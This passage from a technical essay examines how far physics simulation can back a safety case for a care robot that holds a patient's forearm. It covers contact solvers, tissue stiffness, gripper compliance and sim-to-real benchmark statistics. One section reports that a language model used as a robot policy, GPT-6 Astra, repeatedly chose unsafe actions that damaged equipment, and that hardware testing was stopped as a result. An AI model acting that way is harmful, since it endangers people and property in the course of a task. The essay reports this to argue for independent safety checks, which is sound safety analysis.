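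Friction in a gripper's gears resists the patient as well as the motor. Suppose this friction is equivalent to 20 N at the pads. If the motor pushes with 30 N, the grip could be anywhere from 10 to 50 N, depending on which way the gripper last moved. Software that estimates grip from the motor's current could not detect the difference. The patient would also have to press 20 N harder than without friction before the gripper began to yield.

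Backlash lets the pads move a short distance without the motor turning. At the forearm stiffness given in ISO/TS 15066, 40 N per millimetre, half a millimetre of play changes the grip force by 20 N. A position sensor on the motor would miss this movement. Friction and backlash change as the gears wear, so a simulation that matches a new gripper may not match the same gripper a year later. This weakens the claim that the evidence applies to the hardware in use.

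Simulated force sensors can be misleadingly good too. A physics engine can report every contact force it calculates, whereas a real robot has only its sensors, which are noisy and drift. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, estimated the force on each finger of a robot hand from its joint positions, with a typical error of only 0.25 N in ordinary contact. They then held the commanded finger position constant and pressed down on the fingertip. The load averaged about 11 N, but the finger's structure carried it, so the joint readings could stay almost the same while the force changed.

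A patient who twists her arm could load the forearm robot's fingers in a similar way. If the simulation gives the controller the true force, the simulated robot may pass a force-limit test that the real machine would fail. *LLM4Robot-Bench* and He and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the engine's contact forces only for scoring and hiding them from the model that controls the robot.

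### How a physics engine calculates contact

Contact forces come from repulsion between atoms and from microscopic bumps that catch on each other. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can simulate these processes directly at the scale of a robot. Physics engines instead reproduce their two main effects by stopping surfaces from passing through each other and making friction take energy out of sliding.

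The widely used engines that Beker and colleagues discuss advance in short time steps, often of about a millisecond. At each step, the engine predicts how everything would move without contact and then looks for forces that satisfy these conditions at every contact point:

gap ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, gap × N = 0

friction ≤ μN

The gap is the distance between the two surfaces at the end of the step, N is the force pushing them apart, and μ is the coefficient of friction. The condition gap × N = 0 means that the surfaces can push on each other only when they touch. If the friction needed to prevent sliding is below μN, the surfaces stick. Otherwise they slide, and a friction force of μN opposes the motion.

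The engine has to solve these conditions for all contact points together, because a force at one point changes the motion at the others. No known algorithm solves the exact problem efficiently in every case, so most modern simulators solve an easier version. Beker and colleagues describe the errors that result.

One common change adds a little artificial softness to every contact, which guarantees a single solution. Surfaces then overlap in proportion to the force between them, and they can no longer stick completely. In the tutorial's example, a pen held between two fingers slides down however hard the fingers press. A simulated forearm would creep out of the gripper in the same way under a steady pull. Engineers might then tighten the grip more than necessary, or conclude that a patient can always work her arm free, when the real gripper would hold her.

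This softness may have nothing to do with skin. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a comparison of simulation methods, criticised MuJoCo, a popular engine, for setting it without physical justification. MuJoCo derived the value from how easily the touching bodies accelerate, which depends on their mass, although softness should be a property of the material. Abuelsamen notes that overlap, too, depends on a stiffness that somebody chose. He found no study that reported how far a fingertip sinks into an object during a simulated grasp.

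Another simplification makes sliding surfaces separate at a speed equal to μ times their sliding speed, so a box pushed across a table rises slightly. The error disappears when the surfaces stick, so it hardly affects a steady hold, but it returns when the patient pulls her arm through the gripper, which is when the drag on her skin matters most. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) also noted unphysical behaviour in MuJoCo during slipping.

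Some physics engines replace the circular limit on friction with a polygon, which makes friction depend on direction. If the polygon is a square drawn around the circle, friction can be up to 41 percent too high along the diagonals. The simulated gripper would then hold a patient more firmly against a diagonal pull than against a pull straight back.

The most serious problem for the forearm robot is how the engine divides the load between contact points. Beker and colleagues give the example of a box resting on four corners. The laws of motion determine the total force, but many divisions among the corners produce the same motion. Engines with artificial softness tend to spread the load across the contacts. With other methods, the division may depend on the initial guess or the order in which the engine processes the contacts.

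The same problem arises when a gripper pad touches a forearm at dozens of points. The total force may be correct while the calculated pressure under each part of the pad is arbitrary. An engine that spreads the load would also tend to understate the peak pressure under the edge of a crooked pad. A rigid-body simulation is therefore poor evidence that pressure on the skin stays within its limit.

### Why holding is harder to simulate than walking

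Simulation has worked well for walking robots, but Abuelsamen explains that grasping is harder to simulate because it involves many lasting contacts at once, all close to slipping, and because the object is usually much lighter than the mechanism holding it. In these conditions, some solvers add false jamming forces that vanish only when the object slides. By contrast, the choice of contact model and solver hardly affected the speed of a four-legged robot on flat ground in one comparison.

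Solvers can also stop before they finish. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, the Bullet engine may return an unfinished answer when it reaches a fixed number of iterations. The simulation then continues from that answer.

A test in *GS-Playground* (2026) shows how much simulator settings matter during a steady hold. A simulated Panda gripper held a 64-gram object with a grip of about 7 N. The upward force on the object should have equalled its weight, about 0.63 N. The force oscillated widely with one of MuJoCo's methods for advancing time but stayed close to the correct value with another. An evaluation that recorded only whether the object stayed in the gripper could have missed this difference.

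A safety case that uses simulated forces would therefore need to record the solver, the time step and the integration method. The simulator's name isn't enough, because a simulator such as Isaac Lab can run on different physics engines that make different contact errors. Abuelsamen says researchers should report which engine they used.

### Soft tissue and measured forces

A rigid-body engine may represent a forearm as a hard capsule, but a real forearm bulges sideways when a pad presses on it. As the pad sinks in, the tissue becomes stiffer and the contact area grows, which spreads the load. If the pad stays still for several minutes, fluid moves out of the compressed tissue and the force gradually falls. Simulating a ten-minute hold at one millisecond per step takes 600,000 steps, over which small errors in modeling how the tissue relaxes can build up. A purely mechanical simulation also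 leaves out blood flow, so it cannot show whether the hold is cutting off circulation.

Researchers have rarely compared simulated and measured forces for contact that resembles a hold. Cha and colleagues had a real robot finger tap a flat force sensor three times, then repeated the commands in the MuJoCo simulator with the same starting position, controller settings and motor limit. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 5.3 N. That is almost as large as the 6 N per finger the team later aimed for when the hand gripped cardboard boxes. The comparison covered only one finger and one sequence of taps, and the team did not separate the effects of the contact model, the flexible hardware and the motors.

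Better contact models can reduce such errors. *ViTacLab* (2026) simulated a soft touch sensor and compared its sideways forces with those on a real sensor during controlled sliding. A model based only on the depth of overlap had an error of 1.85 N, which a more detailed model cut to 0.53 N. For forces pressing straight into the sensor, the error fell from 2.31 to 0.42 N, but those forces were compared with the Hertz formula, a textbook equation for curved elastic surfaces, rather than with measurements.

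*TaCauchy* (2026) compared real presses on a soft sensor with a finite-element simulation, which divides the material into many small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. The simulation pushed the object in until the calculated force was within 0.08 N of the measured force, and the researchers then compared the simulated sensor images with the real ones. This is a reasonable test of the images, but it cannot show that the simulation would have predicted the force.

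He and colleagues studied a case closer to the forearm robot. They used a real Franka Panda arm to push on the forearm and abdomen of a care manikin, then adjusted the simulated tissue until its curves of force against depth resembled the measured ones. They published the curves but no error figure. They also excluded the robot's withdrawal and used the forearm settings for the upper arm without testing it separately. The researchers acknowledge that a manikin's padding is not human tissue. The padding also does not become firmer, as a patient's tissue does when the patient is frightened.

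Their results can be used to estimate how much an error in the simulated forces would matter. The controller that used a language model completed 102 of 140 simulated tasks, or 72.9 percent. When the researchers also required the peak force to stay below 35 N on the arm and 21 N on the abdomen, the score fell to 56.4 percent. They repeated the calculation with other limits, and lowering the limits by a given factor has the same effect on the score as raising all the forces by that factor. The score would therefore be 35 percent if real forces were 75 percent higher than simulated ones, and 71.4 percent if they were half as high.

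### What 4 mm of movement does to the grip

Suppose the gripper holds the forearm with 30 N when the patient turns her wrist. A forearm is oval, so the turn can put a part that is 4 mm wider between the pads. If the gripper is rigid, the tissue has to compress by the full 4 mm. With a tissue stiffness of 40 N per millimetre, the force rises from 30 N to 190 N, which is above the ISO limit for lasting contact.

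A compliant controller lets the gripper open as the force grows, as if there were a second spring behind the pads. The combined stiffness k of the two springs is given by

1/k = 1/k_tissue + 1/k_controller

If the controller's stiffness is 2 N per millimetre, k is about 1.9 and the same 4 mm adds only about 8 N, for a total of 38 N. The table shows the final grip for three assumptions about the tissue.

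| Controller stiffness | Tissue at 20 N/mm | Tissue at 40 N/mm | Tissue at 60 N/mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid gripper | 110 N | 190 N | 270 N |
| 10 N/mm | 57 N | 62 N | 64 N |
| 2 N/mm | 37 N | 38 N | 38 N |

With a rigid gripper, the result depends heavily on the tissue, which differs from patient to patient. A soft controller makes the result depend on the controller itself and hardly at all on the tissue. A simulation that assumes a stiffness of 2 N per millimetre when the real figure is 10 would predict 38 N instead of 62 N. If it assumed a compliant gripper and the real one was rigid, a robot that applies 190 N would pass.

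The stiffness a patient feels depends on the software, gears, fingers and padding together, not just the value set in the controller. Gear friction equivalent to 20 N at the pads would raise the final grip in the 2 N per millimetre case from 38 to about 57 N, because the gripper would not start to open until the force had risen by 20 N. The calculation also assumes a slow movement. If the patient jerks her arm, the peak could be higher still, because the controller needs time to respond and the fingers have to accelerate before they can give way. Engineers can measure these effects directly by pushing the real gripper open by known distances, at several speeds, and recording the force.

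Cha and colleagues' box experiments show that controller stiffness can change the outcome on real hardware. They tested three stiffness settings on ten boxes each. The softest damaged no boxes but completed only four of the ten tasks. The middle setting completed all ten without damage. The stiffest completed nine but damaged two boxes, and the team observed that the fingers were too stiff to form a stable grasp. An error in the simulated controller could therefore make a robot look too weak to hold a patient, or hide that it squeezes too hard.

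### How the simulated patient differs from a real one

A patient may pull away, tense her muscles, panic, go limp or say "stop". Going limp is the easiest of these to simulate, because the model needs only a body with loose joints, without muscles or decisions. Koh and Qureshi simulated a passive patient and left muscle forces and soft skin to future work. The patient simulated by He et al. has soft tissue and joints that move when the robot pushes, but she is also passive. Such models can help test what happens when someone faints, if their weights and joint limits are right.

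Another approach is to replay recorded human movements. He et al. describe *Human-Robot Gym*, a simulator for training robots to work near people, as mainly driven by motion capture. Replay can show whether a robot avoids a moving arm. It works badly once the robot has gripped that arm, because the arm follows its recorded path however much force the robot applies. The simulated patient behaves as if she were infinitely strong, and the contact forces no longer match those a person could produce.

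Muscle models can represent a patient who tenses up. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) compares detailed bodies that have many muscles with simpler rigid ones that have joint limits and run fast enough for real-time use. *Embodied Human Simulation for Quantitative Design and Analysis of Interactive Robotics* (2026) uses a full-body model to calculate muscle forces and loads inside joints. This could help estimate the strain on a patient's elbow when she pulls, but the estimate would be hard to check because experiments cannot measure these forces and loads directly.

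A simulation must also specify when the held person's muscles contract. In *A Human-In-The-Loop Simulation Framework for Evaluating Control Strategies in Gait Assistive Robots* (2025), the simulated person learns to walk from reference movements and can have better or worse balance. Walking data are plentiful, but there is no comparable collection of recordings of patients panicking while a robot holds them, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve frightening patients to make one.

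Real people can supply some of the missing behaviour. According to *GenPHRI* (2026), *Assistive VR Gym* used real users' responses to improve its simulated people. A person in a virtual-reality headset can turn away or object to what the robot is doing, but she will not react to pain or to feeling trapped unless the equipment also presses on her arm.

For speech, developers could have a second language model play the patient and ask the robot to let go in hundreds of ways, including indirect ones such as "I don't like this". This would usefully test whether the robot recognizes a withdrawal of consent. It would not show how long a real patient waits before speaking, or whether the microphone picks up her voice when she is crying. If the two models had similar training, the simulated patient might also express distress mostly in ways the robot already recognizes.

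Small errors in a simulation can have large effects because the patient and the robot respond to each other. A painful grip makes the patient tense, which makes her arm thicker and firmer and raises the force further. If the simulation sets her pain threshold slightly too high, this sequence never starts. Engineers can therefore use simulated patients to find ways a release might fail, but not to determine how often it will fail with real patients.

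There are still good reasons to use simulation. *Beyond Heuristics* (2026), a study of robots that help people walk, warns that early controllers could injure people with impaired mobility, and testing in simulation avoids that risk. Controllers trained in simulation can also work in contact with moving people. *GenPHRI* cites robot controllers for dressing that transferred from simulation despite soft clothes and moving arms.

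### Which errors engineers can correct

Defenders of simulation can reply that engineers can address most of these errors by measuring a parameter and fitting the model to it, using a more detailed model, or assuming the worst plausible value. Each remedy suits some errors better than others.

| Source of error | Fitting to measurements | More detailed model | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
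| Slow decisions | Works if the data include the slowest responses | Adds little | Works if hardware enforces a time limit |
| Gear friction and backlash | Works until parts wear | Helps if engineers measure its parameters | Works for peak force if the range is known |
| Total grip force | Works near the tested conditions | Helps with tissue that stiffens or relaxes | Works if the gripper's maximum stiffness is known |
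| Pressure under a pad | Needs a pressure map from hardware | Necessary | Possible, but often too cautious |
| Patient's reaction | Lacks data on distress | Adds muscle forces | Can limit strength but not behaviour |

Fitting a simulation to real measurements works best for mechanisms with a few stable parameters. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) adjusted the stiffness and initial tension of a simulated door-handle spring and reproduced the measured forces for three different springs. For a whole robot, *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replays recorded commands in simulation and compares the simulated robot's response with the real robot's. The simulated objects remain free to move instead of being attached to the hand, which could hide a bad grip. Fitting can make a large practical difference. Abuelsamen cites a study that ranked several fitted models by error. The robot succeeded in eight of ten real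 grasps with the best model and none of ten with the worst.

Fitting a simulation to data can also correct the wrong part of the model. In another case that Abuelsamen describes, researchers replayed real recordings and found that the simulated hand and object overlapped. The cause was an error in the object's estimated position, though readers often blame the contact model. Softening the contact to remove the overlap would have made the simulation worse.

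A contact model is harder to fit to people than to door handles because each person is different. The gait framework models the soft harness between person and robot as springs and dampers, which its developers consider appropriate if they tune the parameters for each person. *Beyond Heuristics* fitted such a model to measurements and reduced the error for a person whose data were not used in the fit. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and a comparison with crude models that used an extreme stiffness in every direction. A nurse cannot run calibration presses on an injured arm before dressing it, so for the forearm robot engineers would have to fit a range of values across patients instead of a single value.

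More detailed tissue models are the best remedy for errors in pressure. A finite-element model of the forearm could include bone, muscle, fat and skin, and show where the load concentrates. But it needs material properties for each layer, and those values may be guesses. *LLM4Robot-Bench* uses an estimate for the elasticity of a piece of jelly because the real value could not be measured. Abuelsamen describes a touch-sensor simulation fitted to a finite-element model. The simulation matched the model about three times more closely than the model matched reality, so further fitting could not have removed most of the error.

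*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, observes that simulated training data have so far worked best for tasks where geometry decides the outcome. Some of the forearm robot's tasks are of this kind, such as reaching the arm without hitting the nurse. Engineers can reasonably rely more on simulation for these tasks than for estimating pressure on the skin.

Worst-case bounds are useful when engineers know whether a higher or lower value is more dangerous. The gripper and the patient's arm act like two springs in series, which together are never stiffer than the softer one. If tests show that the gripper's stiffness never exceeds 10 N per millimetre, a slow 4 mm movement can add at most 40 N. A 30 N grip then stays at or below 70 N, however stiff the patient's tissue is. This bound is reliable only if the gripper tests include worn gears and the fastest movement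 the safety case covers.

Friction has no single worst value. High friction makes it harder for the patient to pull free and drags on her skin, while low friction lets the arm slip and may lead the controller to squeeze harder. Engineers therefore have to test both ends of the range and some values in between. If they also assume the slowest model, the weakest skin and the strongest patient, every robot may fail in simulation, including safe ones.

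Bounds can also cover part of the patient's behaviour. Engineers could apply the strongest pull an adult can produce, in every direction, and check the forces on her skin and joints without predicting why she pulls. There is no similar maximum for the ways she might ask to be released or show pain, so a simulation can test only those that somebody thought to include.

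## How well simulated scores predict real ones

Developers can check a simulator by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, then comparing their success rates. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found correlations above 0.9 between simulated and real success rates. A simulator with such a high correlation can help a developer choose between versions of a policy. It supports the safety claims about the forearm robot much less strongly, because these studies counted completed tasks with objects such as blocks, fruit, rope and cloth, and a robot can complete a task while squeezing far too hard.

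### Three measures of agreement

Much of this work follows SIMPLER, a method that Li, Hsu, Gu and colleagues published in 2024 in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. Researchers run each policy in simulation and on the robot from matching starting positions, and record both success rates. They then summarise the agreement across all policies with two numbers.

One is the Pearson correlation coefficient, r:

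r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

Here Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the simulated and real success rates of policy i, and S̄ and R̄ are their averages over all policies. The correlation r is 1 if the points (Sᵢ, Rᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

The other is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which measures how badly simulation misorders the policies:

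violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

For each of the N policies, the calculation takes the largest violation that involves it, then averages these values. Suppose three policies succeed in 50, 60 and 80 percent of real trials and in 55, 70 and 65 percent of simulated ones. Simulation wrongly ranks the second policy above the third, whose real success rate is 20 points higher. The largest violations are therefore 0, 20 and 20 points, and the MMRV is their average, about 13 points, or 0.13.

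Neither number shows whether the simulated scores are too high. The straight line behind a perfect r can lie well above or below the line on which simulated and real scores are equal. Mean bias measures this directly:

mean bias = (1/N) × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

A positive bias means that the policies do better in simulation than in reality, which is the dangerous direction for a safety case.

### What the comparisons found

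In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) reported the closest agreement. They built a simulated copy of a tabletop from a short video and tested three policies in it and on a real robot arm. One task was to put a block into a bowl, and the other was to put a banana and a peach onto a plate. The correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99, with no ranking errors. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success, except for one policy that scored the same in both.

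Three policies are very few for a correlation. If the simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three points would still give an r of at least 0.98 about 6 percent of the time. The results on the two tasks agree, so the correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the bias is hard to estimate. Each policy had 15 real trials per task, so a single trial changes its success rate by almost 7 percentage points.

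The objects in *DREAM* were also rigid. The physics engine simulated only the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface, and the surroundings were just a picture. A nurse standing beside such a scene would appear in the camera images, but the robot's arm would pass through her.

Soft objects are a harder and more relevant test. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, had a robot pack a plush sloth into a small box, thread a rope through a clip and push a rigid T-shaped block into position. They modelled the toy and the rope as dense networks of masses and springs, and tuned the springs until each simulated object moved like the real one in a video of a person handling it. They generated the simulated camera images with Gaussian splatting, which turns a scan of a scene into many small coloured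 blobs that a computer can draw from any angle.

The researchers tested four kinds of policy, each at several stages of training. The correlations were 0.94 for the toy, 0.90 for the rope and 0.92 for the block, and the MMRV ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. These figures depended on careful fitting. When the researchers skipped the step that matched the colours of the simulated images to the robot's cameras, the correlation for the block fell to 0.53. When they gave every spring in the toy the same stiffness, the correlation for the toy fell to 0.69. With Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's general-purpose simulator, the correlation for the rope was only 0.24, and the simulated toy was too unstable for any policy to pack it.

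A high correlation therefore applies only to the simulator tested and the set of objects it was fitted to. The manufacturer of the forearm robot could not cite the plush sloth result as evidence about its own simulator. It would have to compare simulated and real scores using its own grippers and something that resembles an arm.

*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen et al., 2026) compared simulated and real scores under more conditions. It tested four kinds of policy on setting tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth, in familiar and unfamiliar scenes and with familiar and unfamiliar objects. Each combination had 100 simulated trials and 20 real ones. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.91, and the paper describes the platform as a reliable basis for evaluation.

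In their published results, simulated and real success rates agree less closely than that figure suggests. The researchers averaged the scores over the three tasks before calculating the r of 0.91. If each task counts separately, there are 48 pairs of scores instead of 16, and r falls to about 0.80. Averaging also hides the bias on individual tasks. Simulated success was about 1 point too high overall, but 19 points too high for folding cloth and 13 points too low for opening the microwave. Cloth was the only soft object among the three tasks. With unfamiliar cloth in unfamiliar scenes, two of the policies succeeded in about a fifth of simulated trials and in none of the 20 real ones.

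The policies also differed in their training data, with 100 demonstrations per task for those tested in simulation and 50 demonstrations by a human operator for those tested on real robots. The comparison is therefore between training methods more than between identical programs, whereas a safety case must cover the exact version that will hold the patient.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, replaced the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the next camera image from recent images and the robot's actions. The network learned each real task from about 600 recorded episodes, which took one person about six hours to collect. On four tasks, including sweeping up a pile of small pieces and putting a mug on a plate, simulated and real scores correlated strongly, though the simulated scores were slightly too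 high on three of the four.

Because such a network learns from recordings of real contact, it avoids the simplified contact rules of a physics engine. But its output is an image, 128 by 128 pixels by default, with no contact force to compare with a limit. The researchers also tested only arrangements within the range the network had trained on, so the result does not show what happens when a patient does something new.

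| Study | Policies and tasks | Real trials per test | r | MMRV | Simulated minus real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | 3 policies, 2 tasks | 15 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0 | Mostly −7 to −14 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 kinds of policy, 3 tasks | 16 to 27 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.08 to 0.17 | Varies by task |
| Lu and colleagues | 4 kinds of policy, 3 tasks | 20 | 0.91 | – | −13 to +19 points, by task |
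| Wang and colleagues | 4 kinds of policy, 4 tasks | 20 | Strong | – | Slightly positive on 3 tasks |

Small numbers of real trials make the agreement between simulated and real scores look worse than it is. A policy with a true success rate of 70 percent could easily score from 50 to 90 percent in 20 trials, and this random variation lowers the correlation r even if the simulator is perfect. Zhang and colleagues reduced the variation in simulated scores by running 200 simulated trials for each policy, and the lowest correlation was still 0.90.

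The choice of policies, by contrast, makes simulation look more predictive than it would be for the forearm robot. Studies like these usually include both weak and strong policies, and a half-trained policy is easy to distinguish from a finished one in almost any simulator. The candidates for the forearm robot would all be good, and the tests would have to distinguish a policy that fails once in a hundred holds from one that fails once in ten thousand. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that this is much harder. In 13 of their 48 pairs, the real robot succeeded at least 85 percent of the time, but the simulated scores for those 13 ranged from 51 to 91 percent.

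### How a perfect correlation can hide most failures

Suppose engineers test three policies for releasing the patient's arm on request.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real failures per 1,000 | Simulated failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 97% | 100 | 30 |
| B | 95% | 98.5% | 50 | 15 |
| C | 99% | 99.7% | 10 | 3 |

The three points lie on a straight line, so r is exactly 1. The simulated scores put the policies in the right order, so the MMRV is 0. Mean bias is less than 4 points, and the bias for policy C is only 0.7 points. Yet each policy fails 3.3 times as often in reality as in simulation, even though the simulator would be outstanding by the usual standards. If the hospital would accept at most 5 failed releases in 1,000 holds, policy C would meet that limit in simulation but exceed it in use.

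The measures don't reflect this because a rise in the success rate from 99 to 99.7 percent barely affects them, even though it cuts the number of people trapped from 10 to 3 per 1,000. A safety case should therefore compare failure rates, as a ratio, instead of success rates.

Multiplying every simulated failure rate by 3.3 would correct the error only if the ratio stayed the same for other policies and other kinds of failure, and engineers would first need enough real failures to estimate it. The error changed direction between the cloth and microwave tasks on the same simulator, so there is little reason to expect a constant ratio. Statistical methods can combine simulated and real trials more carefully, but they also require real trials.

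Published data from Zhang and colleagues show the same problem trial by trial. They replayed the commands that the real robot had executed in a simulator, using the same starting positions. This removed any differences in what the policy saw, so the remaining differences came mainly from the physics. In the rope task, the robot succeeded in 300 of 405 real trials and the replay succeeded in 304, a difference of 1 percentage point.

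The simulator predicted nearly the right total number of successes, but it misjudged some individual trials. It scored 28 of the 105 real failures as successes and 24 of the 300 real successes as failures, so the errors almost cancelled out in the total. For packing the toy, it scored 37 of 169 real failures as successes. The researchers suspect that the contact or friction model was too simple. The simulator did better with the rigid block, scoring only 1 of 112 real failures as a success, although it also scored 17 of the 80 real successes as failures.

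If the same thing happened with the forearm robot, about a quarter of the holds that went wrong on the bench would look fine when engineers replayed them in simulation. They might then look for the cause in the wrong place, or decide that the bench result was a fluke.

### Separate simulated and real tests in RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks on real two-armed robots, such as stacking bowls, plugging in a charger and taking apart a LEGO model. The researchers warn that the benchmark does not measure how well a policy transfers from simulation to real robots, because they did not build matching pairs of simulated and real tasks. A policy may score differently on the two sets just because the tasks differ.

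The team tried to make the physical tests repeatable. A modular frame fixes the positions of the robot arms, cameras and lights. Before each trial, an operator sees a transparent image of the required layout over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Three evaluators then independently score a recording of the trial under a double-blind procedure.

Each policy goes through 180 real trials, 10 for each task. For one policy, these took 202 minutes, including scene resets. When the team repeated the full test three times for three policies, the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 points, although individual tasks varied more. These results weaken the common objection that physical tests are too slow and too variable to rely on. Tests of holding would take longer, since 180 holds of ten minutes each would take 30 hours, not counting resets.

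The policies scored low both on the real robots and in simulation. In July 2026, the best policy on the real robots, π0.5, completed 12.8 percent of its trials. π0.5 is a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. Human experts who operated the same robots remotely completed every trial. In simulation, the best of 30 policies succeeded in 8.8 percent of trials, and the human experts succeeded in 76 percent.

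Ten policies had scores in both halves. Their published success rates give an r of about 0.63, much lower than in the studies with matched tasks. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth of the ten in simulation and second on the real robots. Yet the MMRV comes to only 0.03, which looks better than the values from the soft-object study. It is this low because most of the real success rates were below 8 percent, so even a serious ranking error involves a gap of only a few percentage points. Similarly, if all the candidates for the forearm robot succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of real trials, the MMRV could never exceed 0.02, even if simulation ranked them in reverse order.

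The real tests also revealed behaviour that a success rate does not measure. Several policies jittered, swung back and forth or repeated a movement that was not working, and some occasionally behaved in ways that the researchers considered critical to safety. The policy DM0 often sent unstable commands that made the robot move erratically, so operators had to watch it closely or intervene. Jitter also appeared in simulation, where it only lowered a policy's score.

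DM0 succeeded in 0.05 percent of simulated trials and in none of the real ones, so a comparison of success rates would show almost perfect agreement between simulation and reality. These rates show that DM0 almost never completes its task, but they do not show that it is dangerous to stand next to.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation and on hardware

The test most relevant to the forearm robot used a general language model as the policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran GPT-6 Astra on all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks without further training. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of both arms, and named a target for one or both grippers. Conventional software rejected impossible targets and planned paths to the others, but did not guarantee safe or collision-free movement.

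Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of trials, ahead of all 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.3 percent. Other language models did far worse with the same setup (GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 percent of trials and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9 percent), so Astra's result is weak evidence about language models in general.

Astra did best when the main difficulty was understanding the task. It succeeded in 31 percent of trials with open-ended instructions, while no specialised policy on the leaderboard reached 5 percent. It succeeded in only 4 percent of trials that required precision. It never inserted a set of tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59 percent of trials. Holding a forearm requires both abilities, since the robot has to understand the nurse's request and then place two grippers accurately on either side of a wound.

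Zhang and colleagues had to stop testing on real robots before they could complete the official test. Astra repeatedly chose physically unreasonable or unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment, but nobody was injured. The researchers do not itemise the incidents, but they judged the system too unsafe for further hardware tests.

The researchers kept 33 real-world trials from 12 of the tasks, and Astra fully succeeded in only one, which involved stacking bowls. Its success rates of 22 percent in simulation and 3 percent in these trials are not directly comparable, because the trials are a selected sample and the real tasks differ from the simulated ones. The researchers' impression was that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

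Another policy, OpenWAM-α, succeeded in 11.9 percent of simulated trials, about half of Astra's rate. On the real robots, it completed the official test and succeeded in 24.4 percent of trials. Anyone choosing between the two by simulated success would have picked Astra, which broke the equipment.

This was partly a failure of scoring, because the benchmark measures progress towards the goal but not how hard an arm hits the table on the way. In one simulated trial, Astra knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block, which the benchmark counts as an unfinished tower. A team that had logged collisions and contact forces in simulation might have foreseen some of the damage. Zhang and colleagues cite the damage to their equipment as one reason they used simulation for their main evaluation.

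Success rates can also omit near misses. In another simulated test, the researchers shifted every movement by a random distance that averaged 10 cm. Astra still picked up the object in three of eight trials by looking at the result of each movement and correcting it. One of its notes recorded a miss of 129 mm. A trial with such a miss counts as a full success if the robot eventually lifts the object. The miss only delays the robot by a few seconds when it is picking up scissors from a table, but a gripper that lands 129 mm off target on a person's forearm could close on the wound.

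Because the test was stopped, Astra has no official score on the real robots and cannot be included in comparisons of simulated and real scores. If testers stop the most dangerous policies early, these comparisons will mainly include policies that were safe enough to finish, and simulators will look more trustworthy than they are.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the incidents show a need to back the model's judgement with independent safety checks and stopping mechanisms. This supports the fourth sub-claim for the forearm robot, that the force limit and the release are independent of the model.

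### From task success to force on a person

None of these six studies compared a simulated force with a measured one on a human body or a dummy. Their evidence is about whether robots finish tasks with objects. He et al. came closer with their care manikin, but they used the measured forces to adjust the simulation, not to test its predictions.

In the soft-object simulator of Zhang, Sha and colleagues, the gripper stops closing when the total contact force reaches a set value. This makes grasps stable and may be adequate for predicting whether a toy ends up in a box. But a programmer chose the grip force in advance, and grip force is one of the quantities a safety case would need the simulator to predict.

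A simulator that underestimates how often a robot succeeds can also underestimate how much force it applies. If the simulated gripper is weaker than the real one, objects slip out of it more often, so simulated success is lower than real success, as in *DREAM*. On a patient's arm, the same error would make the simulated forces too low, even though an engineer might take the lower success rate for a safety margin.

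Small errors in force can also cause very large errors in the rate of harm. Suppose that the peak force on the forearm is normally distributed over many real holds, with a mean of 80 N and a standard deviation of 10 N, and that the simulated force is always exactly 20 percent too low. The correlation between simulated and real forces is then 1. With a limit of 100 N, about 23 in 1,000 real holds exceed it. In simulation, the mean is 64 N and the standard deviation is 8 N, so only about 3 holds in a million exceed the limit, a rate almost 7,000 times lower.

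A success rate for the whole task would not reveal this error, because the robot keeps the arm still in nearly every hold, including the ones that hurt. If success means only that the forearm stays still until the nurse has finished, a hold would count as a success even if the grippers then jammed shut. To use simulated results for the first two sub-claims, engineers would have to compare the simulated peak force, pressure and release time with measurements from the same holds, and check most carefully the holds that came closest to a limit.

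## How language models decide when force on a person is acceptable

Suppose a gripper presses on a patient's forearm with 30 N for eight minutes. If she agreed to this so that a nurse could dress her wound, it is ordinary care. If she said no and the robot closed its gripper, many legal systems would treat the contact as battery, even if the wound healed well. The force sensors would record the same curve in both cases. The cases differ in the decision to hold her, and a language model makes much of that decision in the forearm robot.

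### What separates care from assault

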